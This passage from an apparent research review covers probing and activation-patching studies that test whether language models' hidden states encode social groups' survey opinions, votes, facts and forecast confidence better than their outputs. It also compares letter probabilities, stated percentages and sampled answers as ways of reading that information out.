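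The probe on layer 11 had an average rank correlation between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the pair of traits. The range for L11 H16 was -0.05 to 0.07. Small samples can't explain these low correlations. When Robbani simulated two surveys of the same groups with the real sample sizes, their rankings correlated at 0.81 to 0.86, which is about the best that any prediction could achieve. The probes' correlations were at most 8% of that.

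The probe recovered almost none of the order, even though the training data should have made this fairly easy. When the test half includes young Democrats, the training half usually includes other Democrats and other young people, whose answers to the same question are a good guide to how young Democrats would answer.

The model's own answers ordered the groups slightly better than the probes did, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.11. The hidden states that Robbani read therefore gave the probes no more information about the order of groups than the output already contained. The probes' overall advantage over the output came from predicting how people in general answer each question. The 52 to 66% improvement reported by Jahanparast and colleagues left open this alternative explanation, which seems to be correct at least in this case.

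Their probes could still contain more information about groups than Robbani's. He read layers 1 and 11, while their predictions kept improving until about layer 15. At layer 11 the model may not yet have combined the group with the question, and a linear probe can't combine them. Reducing the hidden states to 128 numbers may also have removed what little group information there was. The reduction keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and with 250 questions but at most 33 groups, most of the variation probably comes from the questions. This can't explain the result for L11 H16, whose output already has only 128 numbers. Running the ranking test on layer 15 or later would be a small experiment and would show much more about the model's knowledge of groups than another comparison of total error.

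### How an accurate average can fail on every question

A map with a correlation of 0.6 is consistent with a ranking with a correlation of 0.05 because the map compares distances averaged over hundreds of questions, and those averages are a poor guide to any single question.

Suppose a survey has two yes-or-no questions. On the first, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say yes, whatever their age. On the second, 60% of young people and 40% of older people say yes, whatever their party. The average distance between young and older Democrats is

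$$\frac{0 + 0.2}{2} = 0.1$$

and the average distance between young Democrats and young Republicans is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0}{2} = 0.2$$

Even if a model's map matched these distances exactly, it would be wrong on the second question, where young Democrats and young Republicans give the same answers but young and older Democrats disagree. On the first question, where the parties do differ, the map still doesn't show which party is more likely to say yes. To predict an answer, the model would need to represent which trait matters for the question and in which direction.

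Robbani's map could not contain such information, because the prompts he used to measure it don't include a question. He therefore measured it again in the probe's prompts, at the point where the model is about to answer, and averaged the hidden states over the same questions for each group. The correlation for L11 H16 dropped from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, from 0.59 to 0.17 for race and party, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. It rose only for race and religion, from 0.33 to 0.49. The map is therefore clear mainly in prompts that describe a person without including a question, and most of it is gone when the model is about to answer.

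What remains can still add up over many questions. If a prediction correlates with the true order of the groups at $r$ on each question, and its errors are independent from one question to the next, the average over $n$ questions correlates at

$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.05$ and 250 questions, the formula gives 0.62. Real surveys don't meet its assumptions, since the true order changes from question to question and Robbani's map compares distances instead of rankings. But the formula shows why a signal too weak to be useful on one question can look strong in an average.

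### Swapping the whole identity

Whatever information about groups the hidden states contain, it may have no effect on the answers. Robbani's simplest test replaces the whole identity in the prompt. He takes the answers that the model gives as group A, then those it gives as group B, and calculates how much closer the second set comes to group B's real answers:

$$\text{gain} = W(\hat p_A,\,p_B) - W(\hat p_B,\,p_B)$$

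On average the gain was about 0.004, while the predictions were about 0.37 away from the survey, which is why he says a full swap moves the predictions by less than 2% of their error. With a different set of questions, the figure was 3.2%.

Comparing the gain with total error makes the effect look smaller than it is, because most of that error is in the average answer, which changing the identity shouldn't correct. It is fairer to compare the gain with the differences between groups. For age and party, the group-blind baseline had an error of 0.133, so a typical group is about that far from the average of the others. A gain of 0.004 is about 3% of that distance. This figure is approximate because the questions weren't the same, but the effect is still very small.

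The formula also measures net progress toward the right answer, so movements in the wrong direction cancel out movements in the right one, and the answers may change more than the 2% suggests. On one question where people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differ by 11 percentage points, swapping the identity moved the prediction by 1.7 points. In two of the three pairs of traits that Robbani first tested, the prediction for a group was about as likely to be closer to another group's real answers as to its own. The model responds a little to the identity, but often in ways unrelated to how the groups differ. Mistral's chat version was almost as unresponsive.

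### Patching one group into another

Robbani also used activation patching. He replaced the outputs of some attention heads for one group with those for another, and measured whether the model's answers moved toward the second group's real answers. His first attempt, which replaced the outputs of one to three heads at the last token, had no effect. But even changing the whole prompt has very little effect, so this test could hardly have detected anything.

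He then made the intervention stronger. He rewrote the prompts so that a single answer token, such as "B", gives the identity, and patched all 32 heads of layer 11 at that token so that the change could spread to every later token. He chose the 20 questions on which the two groups actually differ most. For each pair of traits he tested 12 pairs of groups, which gives 240 trials.

For age and party, the answers moved in the right direction in 59% of the trials, compared with 32% when he patched a random head, which often changed nothing. The average gain was 0.0067, or 41% of the gain from changing the whole identity on the same questions. The effect was indistinguishable from chance for religion and party, and weaker still for race and religion. The maps for these three pairs ranked in the same order by quality, so it looked as though the model relied on its map more where the map was better.

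This pattern disappeared when Robbani repeated the experiment with all six pairs of traits and patched every layer in turn. The table shows the results for layer 11, which he had chosen beforehand because of the map. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if patching had no consistent effect.

| Pair of traits | Map correlation, split halves | Gain from changing the whole identity | p-value for patching layer 11 |
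|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

Robbani ran 12 such tests, six on layer 11 and six on layer 1, so a result needs a p-value below about 0.004 to count as reliable. Only the combination of race and ideology meets this standard, and its map is one of the worst. For this combination, patching recovered 42% of the gain from changing the whole identity. On a yes-or-no question, that would be a shift of less than one percentage point, even though he picked questions on which the groups strongly disagree.

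The evidence is therefore fairly good that the model relies on some information about identity in layer 11 for one pair of traits, but much weaker that it relies more on poor maps than on good ones. A direct comparison of the race and ideology pair with the education and income pair was borderline, with one method finding a reliable difference and another giving a p-value of 0.065. Across the six pairs, the rank correlation between the quality of the map and the strength of patching was 0.26, which means almost nothing with six data points. It was 0.03 when Robbani used the maps he had measured with a question in the prompt. For three of the pairs, changing the whole identity gained 0.0032 or less, so patching had hardly any effect to reproduce.

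A poor map can also hide information that affects the model's output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to compute two features and found that simple features could dominate the distances between internal representations. Two networks that computed the same complicated feature then looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple ones. Something like this could have happened with race and ideology. If the hidden states separate the groups mainly by race, while the groups' answers depend mostly on ideology, the map will match the survey badly, but a small ideological component could still affect the output. Comparing only groups of the same race would test this.

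More generally, the distances between representations inside a network need not follow from what it computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzed simple linear networks mathematically and found that many different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. Similar distances reliably indicate similar function only when the task and the training force the network into one particular arrangement. Nothing is known to force Mistral to arrange social groups in the way that best predicts its survey answers.

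Patching L11 H16 alone never reliably moved the answers in the right direction, and for race and religion it very consistently moved them in the wrong one. To check whether the patch had simply damaged the computation, Robbani inserted the same 128 numbers in a scrambled order. This changed the answers twice as much, but in no consistent direction, so the misleading effect depends on the information about identity. When he pushed the outputs of layer 11 five times as far, the answers moved the wrong way for all three pairs he tested. Features that Jahanparast and colleagues strengthened by at least as much did move the answers toward the target group. However, they measured movement toward the model's own answer for that group, while Robbani measured movement toward the group's real answer. If the model is wrong about a group, its answers can move toward the first and away from the second.

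Robbani ran the patching experiments only on the base version of Mistral-7B. He used just 12 pairs of groups for each pair of traits, so he could have missed moderate effects. The 20 questions for each pair add little, because they all involve the same two identities. The largest average shift he found was a gain of 0.0118 from patching layer 9 for education and income, but the effect varied so much between pairs that it may be chance.

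Patching a single layer can also miss information that several layers contain, since the copies in the other layers remain. Good maps appear in many layers, so this could explain why the pairs with the best maps showed so little effect. Robbani patched layers 11 and 18 together for age and party and found hardly any difference, but he didn't try this for education and income. All these tests measure the probabilities of the answer letters, and the same information might have a larger effect when the model writes its answer in sentences.

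## Forecasting votes from party-related activations

Robbani trained probes on survey answers, as did Jahanparast and colleagues, so it is hard to tell what the probes learned from the surveys and what the models already contained. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on the positions of political parties. They used the probes to help find parts of a model that push it toward naming a party, then measured how strongly descriptions of different voters activate those parts. They used these measurements to predict how people vote and compared the predictions with national election surveys. The probes weren't trained on any voter's answers, so if the predictions beat the model's own outputs, the improvement can't come from what the probes learned from the survey.

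They presented the method, which they call mechanistic forecasting, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested it on seven open models. Six are Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The seventh is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The surveys cover elections in the United States and the United Kingdom (2024), Germany and the Netherlands (2021), New Zealand (2020) and Canada (2019).

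Four of these elections took place before any of the models came out, so the training text may include published analyses of who voted for whom. Remembering those analyses would still count as knowledge in the model, but it is easier than forecasting an election.

### A probe for each party

The training texts come from voting-advice tools, websites where people react to political statements and learn which party is closest to their views. Ball and colleagues used Wahl-O-Mat for Germany, StemWijzer for the Netherlands and Vote Compass for the other four countries. Each text combines a statement with a party's response and its explanation.

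The researchers ran these texts through a model and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. For each party, they trained a linear probe to predict from this average whether a text came from that party. On the held-out tenth of the texts, the probes' F1 scores were consistently above 96%. These scores are less impressive if the texts mention the party by name, since a probe could then succeed without using any information about policy.

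To decide which layers to use, the researchers trained probes on the real party labels and on shuffled labels, then measured the difference in F1 score, which they call the selectivity gap. They calculated this gap for several ranges of layers, with ten random starting points each, and chose the range from 50% to 90% of the model's depth, where the gap was most consistently large. In a 32-layer model, that range is layers 16 to 29. They describe it as a stable default rather than the best choice for every case.

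The gap resembles Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, but it is a weaker control, because each text gets its own random label and no probe can predict such labels for new texts. The shuffled probes scored about 0.33 on average, near chance, against 0.99 for the real ones, so the gap mostly reflects how well the real probes do. It is a sensible way to find layers where the parties are easy to tell apart. Because it doesn't use the election surveys, it also can't favor layers that happen to predict the vote.

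### Value vectors

The probes don't make the forecasts. Ball and colleagues used them to search the feed-forward blocks, which they call MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), for components connected to each party. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum of many fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient:

$$m_\ell = \sum_i c_i\,v_i, \qquad c_i = f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state that enters the block, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are lists of numbers learned in training. The $v_i$, called value vectors, are the same for every prompt, and only the coefficients change. A prompt about a retired conservative and one about a left-wing student therefore add different amounts of the same vectors to the residual stream.

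Each value vector also has a fixed direct effect on every token. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, adding $c_i v_i$ to a hidden state $h$ gives

$$P(t)\propto \exp(u_t\cdot h)\,\exp(c_i\,u_t\cdot v_i)$$

Suppose $u_t\cdot v_i$ is 0.5 for a party's name. A coefficient of 2 then multiplies the name's probability, relative to that of a token the vector doesn't affect, by $e^1$, or about 2.7. This is an approximation because it leaves out the final rescaling and the later layers' effect on the added vector.

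The researchers used a value vector for a party only if it passed two tests. The first measures the cosine similarity between the vector and the probe's weights. This similarity must be an outlier in the vector's layer, falling outside the middle half of the values by more than 2.5 times the width of that half. If the similarities followed a bell curve, only about one vector in 19,000 would lie that far out. But an outlier can still point in a very different direction from the probe. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are so close to perpendicular that a cosine of about 0.06 would be enough to pass.

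The second test checks whether the vector affects the party's name in the output. The researchers reverse the vector's contribution by subtracting it twice, and measure the change:

$$\Delta = \log P(t_o\mid h) - \log P(t_o\mid h-2c_iv_i)$$

They keep the vector only if the reversal lowers the median log-probability of the party's token $t_o$ on held-out data. Some of these vectors point away from the probe's direction, but such a vector can still favor the party if its coefficient is negative.

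To check the selection, they used 1,280 prompts that describe a voter but ask about something unrelated, such as a favorite ice cream. Amplifying the chosen vectors raised the scores of the party tokens, while amplifying the same number of random vectors had no significant effect. This confirms that the chosen vectors can push the model toward a party's name. But they had selected these vectors for a very similar effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the vectors respond correctly to different kinds of voters.

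Some of the vectors may have more to do with a party's name than with its politics. Ball and colleagues list the tokens closest to the top value vectors in Qwen3-14B. These include "left" for Germany's Die Linke and for Kamala Harris. Canada's Liberal Party and Britain's Liberal Democrats have the same five word fragments, including "raries", "RARY" and "rador", which look like the ends of "libraries" and "Labrador". Germany's pro-business FDP and the far-right Forum voor Democratie in the Netherlands have little in common politically, but both names start with F, and they share several tokens, including "Lauderdale", "Fridays" and "(F". A test based on the party's token may favor vectors like these because they help the model spell the name.

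### From a described voter to a forecast

Each prompt describes an invented voter, or persona, by age, gender, education, household income, employment, political orientation, and views on immigration and inequality. It ends with a phrase like "I vote for the party". Ball and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt for each country, in German for Germany and in Dutch for the Netherlands. They sampled the personas so that each trait was as common as it was in the real survey.

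For every prompt, they recorded the coefficients of the chosen value vectors and rescaled them within each layer. The score for party $o$ is the average over its $n_o$ vectors, weighted by how closely each one matches the probe:

$$A_o = \frac{1}{n_o}\sum_i c_i\cos\theta_i$$

They then averaged the scores over all personas with a given trait, such as being in their sixties, and rescaled the averages to add up to one. The rescaling is a convention, because an activation twice as strong need not correspond to twice as many votes.

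The study covers more than 24 million configurations, which are combinations of models, personal characteristics, parties and prompts, according to the University of Bayreuth's press release *How AI Predicts Voting Decisions* (2026). But with eight traits, seven models and the 25 parties and candidates that the paper lists, the study can make at most 1,400 comparisons with real data, and many of them share the same survey respondents.

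In each comparison, the researchers take one party and one trait, and predict how the party's voters are divided among the categories of that trait, for example how many Labour voters are in each age group. They make one prediction from the activations and one from the model's next-token probabilities. For traits with a natural order, such as age, they measure the error as a Wasserstein distance. For the others they use the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The activations win if their prediction is closer to the survey:

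$$D_{\text{output}} - D_{\text{activations}} > 0$$

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which this happens. It counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one.

### Uneven gains

The activations often came closer to the surveys than the output probabilities did, but how often depended on the model, the country and the trait. Ball and colleagues chart the win rates and error sizes but don't state an overall figure for either.

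The gains were clearest for demographic traits in the United States and the United Kingdom, where age, education and employment had high win rates. For household income, the activations did well in Canada but had mixed results in the United States. Demographic predictions were weaker in New Zealand. In Germany and the Netherlands, win rates were similar across demographic traits.

Results for political views varied more. The gains for political orientation were largest in the United Kingdom and much smaller in the Netherlands. Germany had a low win rate for views on immigration despite strong demographic results, while New Zealand's results were better for immigration and inequality than for demographics. Ball and colleagues suggest that the output already reflects traits with an obvious connection to a party, so using the activations adds less. For example, a prompt that describes someone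 as "strongly left" indicates their likely vote much more clearly than one that gives only their age.

For individual parties, the prediction is the party's share of the vote within a category, such as people over 70. Errors differed a lot between parties. For nearly every party and model, the activations improved the prediction for at least some categories. But this is weak evidence, because it would usually happen by chance. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each has a 50% chance of being closer in any given category. With seven age groups, the second forecast would be closer in at least one of them 99% of the time.

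In most countries, instruction-tuned models had higher win rates than their base versions. The researchers conclude that instruction training moves the outputs away from real voting behavior, which makes the activations more useful. Win rates alone can't establish this, because they rise whether the outputs get worse or the activations get better. Comparing each forecast's error before and after instruction training would show which one changed.

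Earlier evidence suggests that instruction training changes models' activations as well as distorting their answers. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) applied a first version of the method to 14 models and the 2021 German election. In most of the base models, the activations favored the far-right AfD. In the instruction-tuned models, they shifted toward the center-right CDU and the other mainstream parties.

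The gains might also come from the party data, since the probes were trained on the parties' positions and the output probabilities were obtained without that data. To test this, Ball and colleagues added one example per party to the prompt and asked for the vote again. These answers were much better than chance but still worse than the activation forecasts for most parties. The comparison is useful but somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on the whole collection and the prompt held only one example per party.

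### When to use the activations

Since the activations don't always help, a researcher needs a way to decide when to use them without knowing the election result. Ball and colleagues propose a rule based on normalized entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} p_g\log p_g$$

$N$ is the number of categories, and $p_g$ is the share that the model's output assigns to category $g$. $H$ is 1 if all categories have equal shares and 0 if one category has everything. The rule uses the activations when $H$ is above 0.85 and the output probabilities otherwise.

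With two categories, any split more even than about 72 to 28 passes this loose threshold. Among cases that passed, using the activations reduced the median error fairly consistently across traits and models. The researchers' explanation is that the output is least informative when it is spread widely, and that many weak internal signals can then add up to a better estimate.

The regression behind the rule is less convincing. It relates entropy to the size of the improvement, but focuses on cases where using the activations had already improved the forecast. So it can show that improvements tend to be larger when entropy is high, but not that they are more likely. Choosing the threshold using five of the elections and testing it on the sixth would show whether it helps forecast a vote whose outcome is unknown.

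### No forecast that ignores the persona

*Reading Between the Tokens* compares the activation forecasts with the model's outputs, with the prompts that include party positions and with random guesses. It doesn't compare them with a simple forecast that ignores the persona, such as one that assumes every age group votes like the country as a whole. So even if the activation forecasts are more accurate than the outputs, that doesn't show that the activations contain correct information about how groups differ.

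The missing baseline matters because a forecast can be more accurate just by responding less to the persona. Suppose an electorate has three age groups, a party's supporters are slightly older than average, and the model's output exaggerates this age difference.

| Forecast of the party's voters | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 24% | 40% | 36% | 0 |
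| Output probabilities | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Activations that ignore age | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Activations that get the age gap backwards | 32% | 40% | 28% | 0.16 |

The third row is the age mix of the electorate. Ball and colleagues weight their averages by how common each category is in the survey, so activations that didn't vary with age would probably produce a forecast like this one. This forecast is much more accurate than the output, and so is the fourth row, in which the party's supporters are younger than average. The entropy rule wouldn't exclude this case, because the output's distribution has a normalized entropy of 0.86.

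Chen and colleagues found that models do exaggerate group differences in this way. Some evidence suggests that the activations also respond too little to group differences. In Ball and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the activation forecasts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a normalized entropy between 0.96 and 0.98 across the six parties, whichever social group the personas belonged to. This means that every group's forecast votes were spread almost evenly. In the real German survey, the values for groups with different political orientations ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. Most of the other models also showed little variation between groups. The later paper changed the method, so its activations may distinguish groups better.

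The pattern across traits partly fits this explanation. A party's voters usually resemble the whole electorate much more in age or gender than in ideology, so a forecast that ignored the persona would do well on demographics and badly on political orientation. The activations' most consistent gains were indeed on demographics. The strong result for political orientation in the United Kingdom doesn't fit, and it may be a better sign of real knowledge than the demographic results.

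A simple check would be to give every category the average activation score and count the wins again. If the win rate stayed the same, the differences between the scores would contain no useful information about the groups. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar check for 14 models that assign a probability to each survey answer. When they predicted individual people's answers from their profiles, all 14 did worse than the overall distribution of other respondents' answers, by a median of 20%. Replacing each model's predictions with its average prediction across all respondents made almost no difference, and the individual predictions beat that average in only seven models. The distribution of other respondents' answers was hard to beat in that survey, and even a regression on the profile information improved on it by only 1%. Predictions for whole groups may leave more room for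 improvement.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the comparison missing here, testing models without any persona and then with traits chosen in different ways. Traits chosen by statistical methods were more useful than those chosen by a language model, especially for questions on which people's answers vary a lot. Ball and colleagues use the same eight traits for every election, so some of the differences between countries may depend on how well those traits predict votes in each country.

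### Tuning and the choice of target

Many choices in the method could change the forecasts. The 2025 preprint used layers from 60% to 90% of the model's depth and kept the 20 best-matching value vectors per layer. The later paper starts at 50%, uses the outlier test and adds the sign reversal. Preliminary experiments without the reversal test found no consistent effect from amplifying the vectors. Researchers also have to decide how to average over tokens, weight the vectors and turn scores into shares.

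In 2025 the researchers warned that the activations don't reproduce the differences between social groups, but in 2026 they recommended using them to improve forecasts. Both conclusions can be right, because the researchers first compared the activations with real voters and later tested whether the activations do better than the outputs. But the method also changed, so the improvement could depend on the new settings. Choosing all the settings on some elections and applying them unchanged to others would help to rule this out.

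Votes are also an unusually convenient target because parties publish their positions on dozens of issues, which provides training text, and each party has a name that can serve as the token to predict. But the forecast may leave out probability the model assigns to another name for the party, such as "Tories" for the Conservatives. An answer like "a fair amount" on Pew's gun question has no platform to train a probe on, and its meaning changes with the question. Ball and colleagues expect the approach to extend to consumer choices, values and policy attitudes, but for a survey question, researchers would first need texts that represent each answer without using the survey results.

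## Encoding a view and being able to voice it

Ball and colleagues compared their forecasts with a model's next-token probabilities, and Jahanparast and colleagues judged their probes against the same kind of output. A model that does badly by this measure may still give a good answer when a researcher asks for the information in another way. For Pew's gun question, there are at least four ways to get a distribution for Democrats out of a model:

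1. A probe predicts the distribution from a hidden state, after training on real survey results.
2. The answer-letter probabilities are the model's next-token probabilities for A, B, C and so on.
3. Stated percentages are the numbers the model writes when a prompt asks what share of Democrats would pick each option.
4. Sampled answers come from having the model answer as a Democrat many times and counting the results.

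Sampling answers and reading letter probabilities can give the same distribution. If the model may write only one letter, and the researcher samples it from the model's probabilities, the share of samples with each letter approaches that letter's probability as the number of samples grows. The two methods can differ when the model writes a sentence before choosing, or writes a series of answers in one response, because each answer then depends on the text before it.

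Asking a model to state percentages requires a different prompt from asking it for an answer letter, so the model computes different hidden states. It produces both the percentages and the letters through the same unembedding. If a model can write accurate percentages, its unembedding doesn't generally block information about groups, though it may still do so when the model answers with a letter.

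### Correct answers that a model almost never gives

Facts are a simpler test case than opinions, because some answers are right and others wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$ and a score $S$ computed from the model,

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

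$\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and the bracket equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

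The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They used three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model writes "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

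One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
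| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would nearly always answer "BMW". It does better when it judges the answers one at a time, but it can't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

Across the 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe always beat the best external score, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model whether an answer is true. This score explains Llama's small gap, since the probe beat the other two external scores by much more. The amount of knowledge that appears hidden therefore depends on how the researcher asks for it.

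In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition that also requires the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. These results are hard to dismiss because of how Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe. They used the model's first-choice answers as correct examples and took incorrect examples from more random sampling, so a probe that had merely learned to recognize likely answers would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

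The hidden knowledge had limited practical use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

The comparison still gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions and the external scores had no training. The three external scores also don't cover every way of asking. Gekhman and colleagues tried having the model write its confidence as a number, the closest equivalent of stated percentages, but dropped this after poor results in early tests.

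Their probe has one advantage over the opinion probes because they trained it mostly on questions the model already answered correctly. It could learn how the model's hidden states mark a correct answer without learning new facts. An opinion probe trains on every group and question in the survey, whether or not the model has any information about them.

### Better calibrated or better informed

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compare a probe's estimates with the probabilities that a model writes. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons in writing about a future event, and then gives an answer and the probability that this answer is right. The probe estimates the same probability from the model's hidden states. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which makes the forecaster, and the others for Goodfire,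 an interpretability company.

They use two measures. The AUC is the chance that a correct forecast gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. The expected calibration error groups forecasts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with how often its forecasts came true:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$, out of $N$ in total. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

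| Model | AUC, probe | AUC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Its only advantage was that its confidence levels were closer to the model's actual accuracy. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. A researcher with a record of past forecasts could correct the stated confidence with a simple conversion table, without looking inside the model.

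In a separate test on competition mathematics, the researchers corrected the stated confidence of a version of Qwen3-8B in this way. Its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers better, with an AUC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best output-based score.

The GLM results are stronger evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the stated numbers, because the probes also ranked the forecasts better. But the reasoning text used by the probes sometimes revealed the answer or a probability. With those cases removed, the probe's advantage in AUC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the margin of error included zero.

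Part of the advantage of opinion probes over letter probabilities may also come from a better scale rather than better information about anyone's views.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompts one at a time. This clearly changed the Eternis model's stated probability in 460 cases, but in 107 of them the written reasoning changed no more than it would between runs. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

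### Describing a group and answering as its members

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can describe a distribution can also produce answers that follow it. They began with a biased coin. The prompt gave the coin's probability of heads and asked for a flip, so the model had the information it needed. Even so, its probabilities for "H" and "T" were often far from the ones in the prompt. The results came much closer when the model wrote out the probabilities or a series of 30 flips.

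They then turned to opinions, using 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read each of a selection of books. The prompts either named a group or also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The error measure is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other:

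$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p) = \tfrac12\sum_{k}\lvert p(k)-\hat p(k)\rvert$$

The table gives the average error over the three surveys and both kinds of prompt. An even split over the options scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | Series of 30 answers | Letter probabilities | Letters with temperature correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
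| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

All three models do worse than an even split when measured by their letter probabilities, but better when measured by the percentages they state. A researcher who looked only at the letter probabilities would conclude that GPT-4 has no useful information about these groups, even though it can write down a fair estimate of their answers.

For the two OpenAI models, the difference is mostly due to overconfidence. Correcting this with temperature scaling closes 86% of the gap between the letters and the stated percentages for GPT-4, and 97% for GPT-3.5. For Llama it closes only about 10%, much as Robbani found for Mistral-7B. So letters do badly for more than one reason, and the reason may differ between model families.

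Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Writing a series of answers instead of percentages raised the error by between 9% (GPT-3.5) and 44% (Anthropic's Opus). Part of the increase is due to chance, so the gap overstates how badly the models sample. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115, because 30 answers can't reproduce exact percentages.

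Stated percentages aren't especially accurate either. On the two American surveys, GPT-4's had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the same distributions. Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive, because people are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks. Their results also include stereotypes. When the prompt only named the group, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of answering that they were very unlikely to read a book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Adding real answers to the prompt made this error much smaller.

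Naming a group reduced the error on the OpinionQA questions when the models wrote series of answers. This suggests that the models can express some information about these groups, not only about the questions.

A model may also simulate a group's answers better than it can state their distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares the two methods on nine tasks from behavioral science. Stated percentages tended to be more accurate for general-purpose models, while simulated answers tended to be more accurate for models trained on data about human behavior. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers counted its simulated answers and last when it had to state the distribution. Its training apparently improved its ability to answer as a person more than its ability to describe people. Stated percentages are therefore not an upper limit on what a model can express.

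### A different most likely answer

If the only problem with letter probabilities were that they are too extreme, they would still favor the same option as the stated percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this in *Speak vs. Know* with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They told each of three open models which country to answer for, then compared the option that received the highest share under each method. The two methods favored different options on 37% of the questions.

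They also measured how well each method matched the real answers, using an alignment score that is 1 for a perfect match:

$$A = 1 - \frac{W(p,\hat p)}{K-1}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $K$ is the number of options. Soft accuracy, the other measure, uses only the most likely option. It is 1 if the model's option matches the survey's, and falls with the number of steps between them.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
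|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, letters | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Alignment, stated percentages | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.843 |
| Soft accuracy, letters | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.748 |
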